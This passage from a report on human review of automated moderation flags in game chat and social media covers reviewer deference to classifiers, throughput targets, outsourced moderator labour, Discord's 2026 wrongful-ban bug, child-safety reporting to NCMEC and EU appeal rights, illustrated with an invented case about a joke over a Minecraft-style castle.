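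Moderators do overrule software at work. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared software's decisions with those of professional moderators on ten uncivil comments from AOL's news pages. The software published seven and sent them for checking, and held the other three for approval. The moderators, who made the final decisions, removed three of the seven published comments and released one of the three held back.

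The professionals disagreed with the software on four comments out of ten, so they did not simply approve its decisions. But OpenWeb, the company that ran the comment system, had picked the comments as typical examples of abuse, and three held comments are far too few to estimate how often moderators release innocent ones. The professionals were also stricter than the software overall, so most of their disagreements led to removals.

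A reviewer who overrules the software can create a wrong penalty as well as prevent one. Barnoy also had decisions on the same comments from 863 registered users, who hadn't seen what the software or the professionals decided. The users agreed with the software 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. The professionals removed three comments that the software had decided to keep, and most users would have kept each of them. However, the users may have been too lenient, and they saw the comments without the surrounding thread.

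None of these studies tested people who review game chat, and none measured how often professional moderators uphold flags known to be wrong, so the 10% and the 1% in the example are assumptions. An operator would have to replace them with measurements of its own staff.

### A queue full of false flags

How strictly a reviewer should judge a message depends on what else is in the queue. Suppose wording like Sam's is ten times as common among the right flags as among the wrong ones. The odds that the threat is real are then:

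odds of a real threat = (right flags / wrong flags) × 10

In the queue of 900 right and 9,990 wrong flags, this gives odds of about 0.9 to 1, or a 47% chance, that the message is a real threat. If 5% of all conversations broke the rule, the same classifier would produce 45,000 right flags and 9,500 wrong ones, and the same message would have a 98% chance of being a real threat. A careful reviewer should therefore be undecided about the message in the first queue and nearly certain it is a real threat in the second.

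Reviewers who move between queues can therefore make mistakes by keeping the same standard. After a month of reviewing profanity, where most flags are right, a reviewer may uphold too many flags for threats. Someone who has spent the month clearing jokes about castles may let a real threat through. The same problem can arise within one queue. If an operator lowers its flagging threshold and fills the queue with innocent chat, a reviewer's habit of agreeing with flags can do much more harm than it did before.

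Reviewers who work through a queue like this may learn to distrust the software and dismiss correct flags. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI sometimes contradicted a person's first answer. Participants switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, rejecting a correct recommendation was significantly more common. The experiment didn't test whether a long run of false flags makes people more dismissive.

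Reviewers can learn to distrust the flags only if they find out that some were wrong. A reviewer who upholds the flag on Sam's message and never hears about the castle will remember the flag as correct. Agudo and colleagues say the officials who use RisCanvi probably didn't know how few of the high-risk inmates reoffended, because the system doesn't display the figure. They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants learned that a program was right 68% of the time, and few changed their predictions to match it. Those participants had made their own predictions first, which may be part of the reason.

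Telling reviewers what share of each queue's flags are correct would be an easy remedy, but a reviewer who hears that 92% of the flags are wrong may start clearing everything, including the 900 real violations.

Planted test cases give reviewers more specific feedback. The operator slips cases with known answers into the queue and checks the decisions, somewhat as Roblox does with its "golden set". Fifty planted false flags are enough to expose serious deference to the flagging system. A reviewer who upholds 10% of wrong flags will make five mistakes on average and has only about a 0.5% chance of making none, compared with 61% for a reviewer who upholds 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% would take many hundreds of cases, although in the example that difference means upholding flags against another 100 innocent players. The operator could detect it by pooling a whole team's results.

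The planted cases have to resemble the ones that go wrong. If policy experts choose them by reading the text alone, they may label a message like Sam's a genuine threat. A better test would put the castle in the game's records, one click away, and note whether the reviewer opened them. An operator that plants many real threats to keep reviewers alert also teaches them to expect more threats than the queue contains, and they may then uphold more flags on jokes.

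### Second reviewers

An operator can also require two reviewers to agree before it penalises anyone. In the example, the first reviewers uphold 1,854 flags, so sending only those to a second reviewer adds about 17% to the work. If the second reviewers are as accurate as the first and make their mistakes independently, they uphold about 812 of the correct flags and 100 of the wrong ones. The share of penalties that are wrong falls from 54% to about 11%, but another 43 offenders go unpenalised.

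As with a second classifier, the gain from a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose that in half of the 999 wrongly upheld cases, as in Sam's, anyone who read only the text would uphold the flag. The second reviewers would uphold all of those and 10% of the rest, about 550 altogether, and 40% of the penalties would still be wrong.

The second reviewer may also defer to the first. If only upheld cases get a second review, second reviewers know that a colleague upheld the flag, even if the screen doesn't show it. Mixing in some of the 9,036 cases that the first reviewers cleared would hide the earlier decision. This would rarely catch a missed offender, because only 45 of those cases, about one in 200, contain a real violation.

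In cases like Sam's, it matters more that the second reviewer has different information than that they are a different person. A reviewer who can open the game's records or ask Lee could find the castle.

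## Outsourced review under throughput targets

The reviewer can use the game's records to clear Sam only if there is time to open them. Moderators, their unions and many labour researchers think that reviewers seldom have that time, and that someone who must decide many hundreds of cases a day is a human check in name only. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies and civil society. She attributes companies' failures partly to exploitative labour practices, chronic underinvestment in safety and the pressures of global scale.

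Operators reply that automation gives reviewers more time, because software handles the easy cases. Roblox (2024) said that its automated tools had become more accurate than human moderators at simple, repeatable tasks, and that this freed people for harder ones. Xbox says its reviewers "remain central to applying judgment to complex situations".

This reply is right only if operators keep enough reviewers. Suppose 100 cases include 80 easy ones that take 15 seconds each and 20 hard ones that take 90, an average of 30 seconds. If software takes over 60 of the easy cases, the remaining 40 need an average of 52.5 seconds. Total work falls by 30%, from 3,000 seconds to 2,100. If the operator cuts staff by 30%, reviewers still have as much time for each hard case as before. If it cuts staff by 60% to match the drop in cases, they have an average of 30 seconds per case instead of the 52.5 they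 need.

Antena 3's *Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet*, citing the Guardian, reports that TikTok dismissed about 400 moderators in London before Christmas 2025. Their union said the moderators had complained of too much work and too few resources. TikTok calls the resulting legal claim unfounded and says AI cut moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year. That may be a real benefit, but the figure doesn't measure how long the remaining moderators have for a hard case. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn write in *Inside content moderation* that moderators don't always get the extra time for difficult decisions, and that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing.

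### Who reviews game chat

Roblox's *Driving civility and safety for all users* (2024) reports that 10% of the company's full-time employees and "thousands of contractors" work only on trust and safety, which includes much besides chat. Gizmodo's *Roblox is playing dumb about the bots and predators on its platform* puts the number of moderators at 3,000 at a time when players sent 50,000 chat messages a second, or about 1.4 million messages a day for each moderator.

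Hindenburg Research, an investment firm, made the most specific claim about pay and location. It alleged that Roblox had outsourced most safety monitoring to workers in Asia, who earned $12 a day and had limited power to ban offenders permanently (Fortune, 2024). The firm had bet on a fall in Roblox's share price, so the pay figure needs independent confirmation. In another article that week, Fortune (2024) cited an anonymous Roblox moderator whose team received hundreds of escalated child-safety reports a day, far too many to clear. Both accounts are two years old, and Roblox may have added staff since.

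Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) again mentions "thousands of human moderators", but doesn't separate employees from contractors or give the time they spend on a case. In the European Union, Roblox took 2,563,531 measures on its own initiative in 2025, covering everything from chat to scams, and 749,536 of them had some human involvement. Account suspensions and terminations totaled 599,248. Because that is fewer than the number of measures with human involvement, a person could have been involved in every account penalty, but the totals don't prove it.

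Roblox also reports that software alone processed none of the 409,852 notices of illegal content it received from EU users, and that the median time to a decision was under an hour. According to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*, Roblox's median time to action in escalated cases is about ten minutes. These short times are good for players waiting for help, but they include time in the queue, so they don't measure how long the reviewer spent reading, which could have been minutes or only seconds.

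Other game companies disclose even less. Epic Games describes a combination of automated tools and human moderators without saying who employs the moderators. In April 2026, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam to explain, among other things, how their staffing meets the government's expectations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued transparency reporting notices to Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite, and Steam* (2026). The regulator has published such answers before, in a report on child sexual exploitation with separate sections on staff numbers and language coverage (eSafety Commissioner, 2025).

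### Matching reviewers to languages

A reviewer who doesn't know Spanish slang well will take longer to understand a joke, and may never understand it. Contractors know that language skills are scarce, and evidence from social media moderation suggests they value some languages more than others. In Barcelona, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after losing its contract to moderate content for Meta. More than half of them had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). When Covalen, another Meta contractor, cut jobs in Dublin, it mainly redeployed people with long service or in-demand European languages, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies*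 (2026).

Neither dispute shows that a contractor gave reviewers material in languages they didn't know. But a report first written in 2020 found that Facebook had expanded into distant markets without enough moderators who understood the local languages and cultures (NYU Stern, 2024).

Roblox says it shut down chat in most of the Middle East because of the state of its Arabic moderation technology. But in PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off"* (2026), Roblox's regional manager did not address how many moderators the company had. A shortage of Arabic-speaking reviewers could delay the return of chat as much as weak software could.

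### Daily targets

The best evidence on throughput targets comes from social media companies. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East in an eight-hour shift. They had low pay, little training and long guidelines that the platforms often treated as trade secrets.

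TikTok's own London employees told Wootton-Cane about similar targets in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*. One said the company had at some point expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 700 to 2,000 items a day for moderators in general. The last column of the table is eight hours divided by the number of items, with no allowance for breaks.

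| Moderators | Items a day | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|
| India, several platforms (University of Queensland) | about 1,500 | 19 |
| London, TikTok (Wootton-Cane) | 1,200 | 24 |
| General estimate (Lewitzka and colleagues) | 700–2,000 | 14–41 |

The figures roughly agree across different countries and kinds of employer, although sixteen interviews can't establish what is normal across an industry, and TikTok's whistleblowers were in a dispute with their employer. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* reports that separate fieldwork in India, with 38 interviews including moderators and contracting companies, also found quality and quantity targets and decisions made "within a few seconds". Game reviewers may have easier targets, and a line of chat takes less time to read than a video takes to watch, but a grooming conversation can take much longer.

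Software may also enforce the pace. TikTok's moderators described a "utilisation rate" that penalised them if they didn't move the mouse or interact with the screen within fixed time limits, regardless of what was on screen. Their results determined their grades, which determined their bonuses. Under such a system, a reviewer who sits still to read two years of Sam and Lee's messages looks idle. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for Germany's development ministry, argues that such algorithmic management makes moderators' jobs more precarious and calls for clear standards.

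### A 30-second target and a 90-second case

In this invented example, a reviewer of game chat spends seven hours a day on cases and has to average 30 seconds per case, or 840 cases a day. Deciding from the flagged message alone takes 20 seconds. Also reading the chat history and the game's records raises the total to 90 seconds.

Each full reading takes 60 seconds more than the allowance, and each quick decision takes ten seconds less. It therefore takes six quick decisions to make up the time for one full reading, so the reviewer can look up the context in one case out of seven, or 120 a day. Suppose that in 210 of the day's cases, as in Sam's, the message looks like a violation but the context clears the player. Even a reviewer who knew which 210 they were would run out of time with 90 left. If the reviewer upholds the flag whenever a message looks like a violation, those 90 innocent players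 receive a penalty.

The design of the screen can make this worse. Suppose upholding a flag takes one click, while overturning it requires a written reason that takes another 30 seconds. Clearing Sam now takes two minutes, and the reviewer needs nine quick decisions to make up the time. The reviewer can now clear only 84 players this way, down from 120, and 126 innocent players receive a penalty, even though nobody has told the reviewer to agree with the software.

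Small differences in effort seem to affect moderators' decisions. On some platforms that Chatterjee and colleagues studied, removing a post took two steps, while de-ranking it, which makes it less visible, took four, so moderators were more likely to remove posts. NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* quotes one of them, who worked on audio for an Indian platform and "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". Moderators also relied on automated tools to remove flagged words and phrases because this was quicker than judging the post independently. Some of the deference to automated tools that laboratory studies attribute to psychology may therefore be a sensible response to time pressure.

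### Scoring reviewers against the wrong answer

The moderators in India also had to reach 95% accuracy, which allows 75 mistakes in a shift of 1,500 items. If messages like Sam's make up less than 5% of the queue, a reviewer can get every one of them wrong and still meet the target.

The effect of a quality check depends heavily on how it defines a mistake. Suppose it counts any disagreement with the flag as a mistake, and one flag in ten is wrong. A reviewer who decides every case correctly will score 90% and fail, while one who upholds every flag will score 100%. In the earlier queue, where 92% of the flags were wrong, a manager would quickly notice that this scoring was absurd. The scoring does more harm where the software is fairly accurate, because correct decisions to overturn a flag are then rare enough to look like reviewers' mistakes.

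A check against a policy script has a different weakness. If the script defines a threat as a violent act with a place and a time, Sam's message qualifies. A reviewer who clears Sam because of the castle is right but can't cite a line in the script to support the decision.

Checking a reviewer's decision against colleagues' decisions can penalize a correct one, because the colleagues may all lack the same information. Suppose three colleagues see only the text, and each independently has an 80% chance of upholding the flag. At least two of them will uphold it about 90% of the time, and the check will then count a reviewer as wrong for clearing the flag after opening the game's records and finding the castle.

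A reviewer can contest a bad score, but NYU Stern found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up moderators' time and attention and made the workplace less pleasant. With a target of 30 seconds per case, a ten-minute dispute takes the time allotted to 20 cases. Some reviewers also can't afford to lose the job. Chatterjee told the University of Queensland that moderators in India were unlikely to complain because work was so scarce. At Covalen, staff with less than two years' service received nothing when they lost their jobs, and strikers were angry that the company had offered many Asian workers no help with work permits or visas.

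The reviewer also risks more by clearing a real threat than by upholding a mistaken flag. If someone burns down Lee's house, the operator will certainly look up who cleared the threat, whereas probably nobody will ever find out about a mistaken flag if Sam doesn't appeal.

### Pressure to clear cases

A hurried reviewer may also dismiss too many cases. Time pressure favours whichever decision takes the least work, and in some queues that is "no violation". Dismissing a case may take one click, while a penalty may require the reviewer to pick a category, attach evidence and pass the case to an investigations team.

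Reports from players probably create this pressure more often than automated flags do, because so many of them lead nowhere. Xbox received 39 million in 2025 and acted on 9.6% of them, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*. If all those outcomes were correct, a reviewer with the same mix of cases who dismissed everything would be right 90% of the time. One who caught only half of the real violations and dismissed everything else would score 95%. (Software may have handled many of the reports, and several players may have reported the same incident, so the 9.6% isn't a measure of how honest players are.)

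A 95% target can hide missed offenders in one queue and wrongly penalised players in another. An operator would need to score the two kinds of mistake separately and check which decision takes fewer clicks.

Reviewers who can choose their cases can also leave the difficult ones for later. Chatterjee watched moderators' screens and saw them take the quick cases first, so the complex ones stayed open. If a game suspends chat while a serious case waits, as Fortnite does for suspected threats, this would lengthen the suspension for players whose cases need the most thought. If the game leaves chat on, a groomer could keep messaging a child for longer before anyone reviews the case.

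### Hurry, fatigue and distress

It is hard to say how much accuracy falls when moderators hurry. Chatterjee and colleagues documented shortcuts but not error rates, and the Twitter simulation assumed that speed did not affect accuracy. No published experiment seems to have given moderators different amounts of time for the same cases.

An operator could test whether time pressure leads reviewers to uphold more false flags by planting some and randomly giving reviewers either 30 or 90 seconds for each. If reviewers upheld 10% of these flags at the faster pace and 5% at the slower, about 435 decisions at each pace would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The operator could also check its existing records. If the same reviewer upholds more flags in the last hour of a shift than in the first, on a similar mix of cases, fatigue or the daily target is a likely cause.

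*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which highlighting offensive words, or explaining which policy a post broke, made review faster. This is useful if reviewers spend the time saved reading the rest of the conversation. If the operator raises the quota instead, they will have even more reason to read only the highlighted words.

The distress the work causes could affect judgement too. TikTok moderators told Wootton-Cane that they or their colleagues had skipped breaks to get better grades, and one had seen a neurologist about headaches. People who read abuse all day may also come to see it as normal and let more of it through. Participants in Park and colleagues' study worried about this and thought softening the language protected them.

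The study tested such softening on 80 people who acted as moderators for a fictional news site. One group saw hateful comments in their original wording. For three other groups, software hid the target of the hatred. It also paraphrased the offensive words for two of these groups, one of which could click to see the original. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, and the two groups that saw paraphrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the changes did not reduce fatigue or negative emotions.

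This suggests that paraphrasing can shield reviewers without making them less accurate, although the participants didn't do the job for months. However, people who saw the softened comments rated them as less severe, which could matter where the severity of an insult determines the length of a ban.

Blurring images seems less popular with professionals. In earlier research reviewed by Lewitzka and colleagues, 37 working moderators reported less positive mood after two weeks with blurred images and found them frustrating. Other moderators have said that such tools interfere with accurate work. Paraphrasing text could also interfere with accuracy. If a paraphrase of Sam's message replaced "it" with "your home", it would settle the one question the reviewer is supposed to answer.

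### More time for some cases

The simplest remedy is to vary the time allowed for each case. In the example, the reviewer needs 20 seconds for 630 of the day's cases and 90 seconds for the other 210, an average of 37.5. The operator would pay for 25% more time than with a 30-second target, much less than if it tripled the allowance for every case. It could set the allowance by category and conversation length, and let reviewers stop the clock when a case is harder than it looked. Some reviewers would stop it to rest, which a manager might decide to tolerate.

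A better review screen could achieve almost as much. If showing the chat history and the game's records beside the message cut a full reading from 90 seconds to 40, the average review time would fall to 25 seconds. The reviewer could then check all 210 cases within the existing target. The University of Queensland also recommends simple changes to moderators' software. An operator could start by making it as easy to overturn a flag as to uphold it, requiring a written reason for both decisions or for neither.

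The cost of more review time depends heavily on wages. If Hindenburg's $12 a day is right and covers eight hours, another minute on a case costs 2.5 cents, compared with 33 cents at $20 an hour. Traffic on Roblox's scale would produce 1.3 million flags a day at the invented rates, so an extra minute on each would add about $32,500 a day at the lower wage and $433,000 at the higher one. Cost is a poor reason not to let someone read the conversation at the lower wage, but an operator paying the higher wage would have good reason to reserve the extra minute for cases that could end in a ban.

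### Rewarding correct reversals

An operator could also credit reviewers for justified reversals. The credit should depend on evidence, such as a link to the record of Sam's castle, because a bonus for every reversal would create the opposite bias by rewarding reviewers who clear everyone. Correctly upholding a flag in an equally difficult case should earn the same credit.

A contractor that judges which of its own staff's reversals were justified has an interest in finding them accurate. The judgments would be much more convincing if they came from auditors who work for someone else, have the game's records and plenty of time, and see neither the flag nor the first decision. Checking 1% of the example's 840 cases at five minutes each would take about 42 minutes and add 10% to the cost of the shift. That is only about eight cases a day, but over 20 shifts it comes to 168 for each reviewer,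 enough to identify anyone who upholds nearly everything.

Audits would also give regulators more useful information than headcounts. The University of Queensland wants platforms to disclose how much they spend on in-house and outsourced moderators. This would expose a company that spends almost nothing, but not one that spends a lot and still gives reviewers 20 seconds per case.

### Employing reviewers directly

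Unions often see outsourcing itself as the problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that social media companies generally hire moderators through intermediaries, which distances the companies from the workers. Christy Hoffman, head of the union federation UNI Global, said during the Covalen strike that under this model "responsibility is pushed down the supply chain". Covalen replied that it respected the workers' right to strike and remained committed to talking to them directly.

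Employing reviewers directly could improve the review of game chat, because employees can more easily see gameplay records, ask the designers whether players can burn down castles, and tell the classifier's developers that it keeps misreading jokes about it. The operator would also find it harder to blame someone else for the targets.

But TikTok employed its London moderators directly, and they described reviewing 1,200 videos a day, software that penalised them for sitting still, and bonuses that depended on their grades. If their account is accurate, changing the employer does little for players like Sam unless the targets change too. The moderators' union said they wanted more say in their workflows, which might help more, since reviewers know best which cases they can't decide in 24 seconds. An operator that dislikes what they say can still move the work elsewhere. The moderators feared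 that TikTok would outsource the remaining jobs to lower-paid workers in Morocco, Kenya and Ghana, and Wootton-Cane saw advertisements for moderators in Morocco on the company's internal platform. TikTok said only that it continued to have trust and safety roles in a variety of places.

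## Wrong penalties, wrong reports and appeals

If the reviewer upholds the flag on Sam's message, then under Epic's rules Sam permanently loses the account and the company refers the case to the police. Someone could still find out about the castle, but only if Sam appeals.

### From a muted chat to a lost account

A player wrongly muted for one day misses some conversation, and then the mute expires. A permanent ban also takes away the player's friends list and usually everything they have bought, because outfits and in-game currency are tied to the account.

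Penalties for speech seem to be permanent much less often than penalties for fraud. In the European Union in 2025, Roblox on its own initiative suspended 59,886 accounts for "illegal or harmful speech" and terminated 121. For scams and fraud, it suspended 84,101 and terminated 63,561. The speech category isn't limited to chat, and the counts exclude penalties that followed a player's report.

A short penalty can matter after it ends, because Roblox considers an account's history when it chooses the next one. If a player accepts a mistaken three-day mute because appealing is too much trouble, they may later get a suspension when they would otherwise have received a warning.

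### Discord's wrongful bans

Between May and July 2026, Discord, a chat service many players use alongside their games, kept thousands of people banned after its staff had cleared them. The case involved images rather than chat text, but the fault was in the steps around the review, and game operators have similar steps.

Discord compares uploaded pictures with known abuse material. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes the usual technique, perceptual hashing. Software converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value for its brightness relative to its neighbours. This code changes little when someone compresses the picture, so it can still match a slightly altered copy. But the method also discards most of the detail, so two unrelated pictures can have similar codes. A chessboard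 has little detail, which may be why it was vulnerable to a false match.

Discord knew that such matches could be wrong. It explained in a statement, quoted in full by the forum user donn (2026) in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, that the software should only have paused a user's uploads until staff had checked the match. A bug made it ban the account instead. When staff cleared the account, the same bug stopped the software from lifting the ban. This happened to about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over the first weekend of July.

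The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* (2026) reports that Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only the weekend's 200 or so bans to grid-like pictures. The other 8,000 or so people had posted "other benign images", though much of the coverage blamed pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Only teaching the software to recognise chessboards would therefore have prevented few of the bans.

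Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) reported one user's claim that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot. Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected, but a community note on its post disputed this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). Discord's statement offered no compensation. After an earlier wave of false child-safety bans, linked to the server for the game Marvel Rivals, the company had given the people affected three months of its paid subscription, according to TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*.

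According to Discord, the reviewers recognised the false matches and cleared the accounts, but the users stayed banned because the software never carried out the reviewers' decisions. Better training or more time per case would not have helped.

A fault like this could affect more players than reviewers' mistakes do. In the earlier example, reviewers correctly clear 8,991 of the 9,990 wrong flags and uphold the other 999. If the software had already restricted every flagged account and failed to lift one in ten of the restrictions on cleared players, another 899 innocent players would stay restricted. A report on the reviewers' accuracy would not include them. Epic's procedure for threats also suspends Sam's chat before the investigation and has to restore it afterwards.

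It is also unclear how many of Discord's image matches staff still review before the company acts. In April, Discord (2026) told the US Senate that it was expanding the volume of known abuse material on which software acts "fully automatically", by removing the content, penalising the account and filing a report. In July, however, Discord said that staff always review flagged content before any action. Perhaps software acts alone only on matches to codes that experts have validated, while staff review looser matches. Discord hasn't linked the expansion to the bug.

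### Reports to the authorities

A company can restore an account in seconds, but it can't undo a police visit. Its review also affects whether investigators need a warrant to open a reported file. According to Techdirt, US law lets NCMEC and the police open the file without one if someone at the company has already opened it. In 2021, a federal appeals court required a warrant for files that nobody at the company had opened.

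In March 2026 NCMEC answered questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, about the quality of companies' reports. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) lists NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. Its two complaints about Roblox were that the company's reports about online chats failed to identify the child victim, and that the company reported far fewer cases of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children into acts such as self-harm, than members of the public did. Grassley wrote to all eight companies on 8 April.

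In its first reply, on 22 April, Roblox (2026) denied that its reports had significant quality problems, but accepted that a report listing several children's accounts could leave the police unsure which child was the victim. Roblox had wanted to pass on all the evidence it might have, but recognised that more information without context "may overload law enforcement". It was considering moving background chat into a separate attachment labelled "informational".

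Two days later, Roblox and NCMEC staff went through old reports together. Roblox (2026) was more forthcoming in its second letter, sent on 21 May. Some people it had listed as "victims" might have been better described as "bystanders" who had only taken part in the same chat. The chat logs needed a standard format, and investigators could miss the notes, which often held the key context, because they came at the end.

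If an adult in a group chat asks one of four children for pictures, the other three are bystanders. A report that lists them as victims doesn't accuse them of anything, but the police may contact three wrong families before the right one.

Discord withholds the account information of people in a reported chat who did nothing reportable. This protects a player like Lee from appearing in a police file just for receiving a message, but it could also hide the identity of a child the police need to find. NCMEC complained that missing details in Discord's chat reports made the reports impossible to act on.

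After this meeting, Roblox also introduced its new reporting threshold, meant to cut "noise", but disclosed neither the old threshold nor the new one. A stricter threshold should help investigators find urgent cases, but it may also hold back an early sign of grooming that is only recognizable alongside another company's report. NCMEC wanted less noise and more reports of sadistic exploitation, but a single threshold can't do both. By August, NCMEC was at least satisfied with the direction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC said that Roblox had significantly improved how it identified the victim and had given its reporting staff more training.

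An unclear report can describe a real crime, so Roblox's unclear reports don't show that it reported innocent players. Police closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because they had too little information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026), and some of those cases may have involved real offenders.

Other reports were false. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that it had reported 1,098,047 instances of possible abuse material in 2025, and that people who reviewed them afterwards confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives, which Amazon retracted. These came from scans of public web pages for AI training data, not from anyone's chat, and the reports named no suspects. The case shows what can happen when a company reports before review, but not how often game companies accuse the wrong player.

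| Problem with the report | Example | Was the suspicion wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear which child is the victim | Roblox | Not necessarily |
| Too little information to investigate | Facebook, Instagram | Not necessarily |
| Adult or gory content unrelated to children | Discord | Yes, as a report of child exploitation |
| Harmless material mistaken for abuse | Amazon | Yes, but the report named nobody |

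Meta's case is probably the closest to a false accusation in chat. NCMEC faulted the company for not dealing with false positives from its "adult classifier", which looks for users who lie about their age. If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, an ordinary conversation between classmates can look like grooming. NCMEC may not be able to spot this mistake from the report.

### Rights to reasons, an appeal and a human decision

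In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they remove it or suspend an account over it. They must say which rule the user broke, what facts the decision was based on, whether software was involved and how to contest the decision. Quoting the message in the notice to Sam would at least reveal the misunderstanding, which the phrase "threatening behaviour" alone would not do.

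The right to appeal applies to a narrower group, "online platforms", which store users' content and make it available to the public. According to Maynard's *DSA appeals*, a user can first complain to the company free of charge and then go to an outside dispute body, though a company may suspend people who abuse the process. Software can do much of the work of handling complaints, but it can't decide them alone, because the Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions.

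Epic Games and Roblox both report under the Act, and Epic's report covers services including Fortnite, Rocket League and Fall Guys. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules. Roblox is exempt from the extra duties of the largest platforms, such as independent audits. Those duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*).

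The Act's preamble says private messaging services are not online platforms, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. But a game can be a platform because its players publish worlds in it, and also carry private messages. Sam's legal right to appeal a ban is therefore less certain if the ban was for a direct message than if it was for a public post. Epic and Roblox both offer appeals anyway, and players outside the EU mostly depend on what the company offers.

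The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any game that handles the personal data of players in the EU, whatever its size. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their own account and contest the result. A one-day mute almost certainly doesn't meet the threshold for a significant effect. The loss of an account with years of purchases might, and a report to the police is more likely to.

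A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every flag without reading it. European regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by a person with the authority to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Nobody has settled how the ruling applies to a game's own classifier and reviewers. But if reviewers nearly always follow the score, their deference could become a legal problem as well as a psychological one.

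### What happened to three million appeals

Roblox received 3,130,004 appeals from EU users in 2025. They concerned every kind of content, not only chat.

| Appeal against | Appeals | Reversed | Partly reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | 374,241 | 95,266 (25%) | 25,407 (7%) | 253,568 (68%) |
| Suspension or termination of an account | 2,755,763 | 295,591 (11%) | 39 (0%) | 2,460,133 (89%) |
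| All | 3,130,004 | 390,857 (12%) | 25,446 (1%) | 2,713,701 (87%) |

The 295,591 reversed account penalties are evidence that appeals help many players. The median appeal took less than an hour, but that doesn't prove that software decided the appeals. At a minute each, 18 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year could have read all the appeals, though a minute may not be enough to find the relevant evidence.

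Unity, which supplies technology to game makers, reports smaller numbers on its *Digital Services Act* page. It reversed its decision in 97 of 615 appeals (16%) in what it calls "other services", and in none of the four complaints about its online platforms.

Social media companies reverse more of the decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard, who managed Roblox's report, found that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. That figure mostly reflects TikTok, Meta and Google.

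Very few players take an appeal outside the company. Outside dispute bodies sent Roblox 247 complaints in 2025, about one for every 12,700 internal appeals. They upheld 62 of Roblox's decisions, reversed 26 and partly reversed one. Another 72 complaints ended without a ruling because Roblox had already changed its decision or the body found the complaint inadmissible. The median case took 43 days, which is longer than Fortnite keeps ordinary direct messages. An operator that deletes chat on a schedule therefore has to save disputed conversations separately, or the dispute body may have no chat to review.

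The dispute bodies also depend on the company for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content the centre needs to review their decisions. The centre handles social media, not games, but the problem would be worse for Sam because the operator would have to hand over the game's records as well as the message.

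### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

We can't conclude from appeals that Roblox wrongly penalises 11% of the accounts it suspends or terminates, or that social media companies make about three times as many mistakes, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those penalised. Many innocent players never appeal, particularly when a mute will end before anyone answers, and some offenders appeal every penalty.

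The share of Roblox's penalties that players appeal is unknown. EU users filed about 2.76 million appeals over accounts, 4.6 times the 599,248 account penalties that Roblox imposed on its own initiative. But that count leaves out penalties that followed a player's report, and some players may have appealed more than once.

The result of an appeal also depends on what the second reviewer can see. In the earlier example, reviewers penalised 855 offenders and 999 innocent players. Suppose 20% of the innocent players appeal, and appeal reviewers wrongly let off 5% of the offenders who appeal. The next table varies the other assumptions.

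| Offenders who appeal | What the appeal reviewer sees | Innocent appellants cleared | Reversal rate | Innocent players still penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
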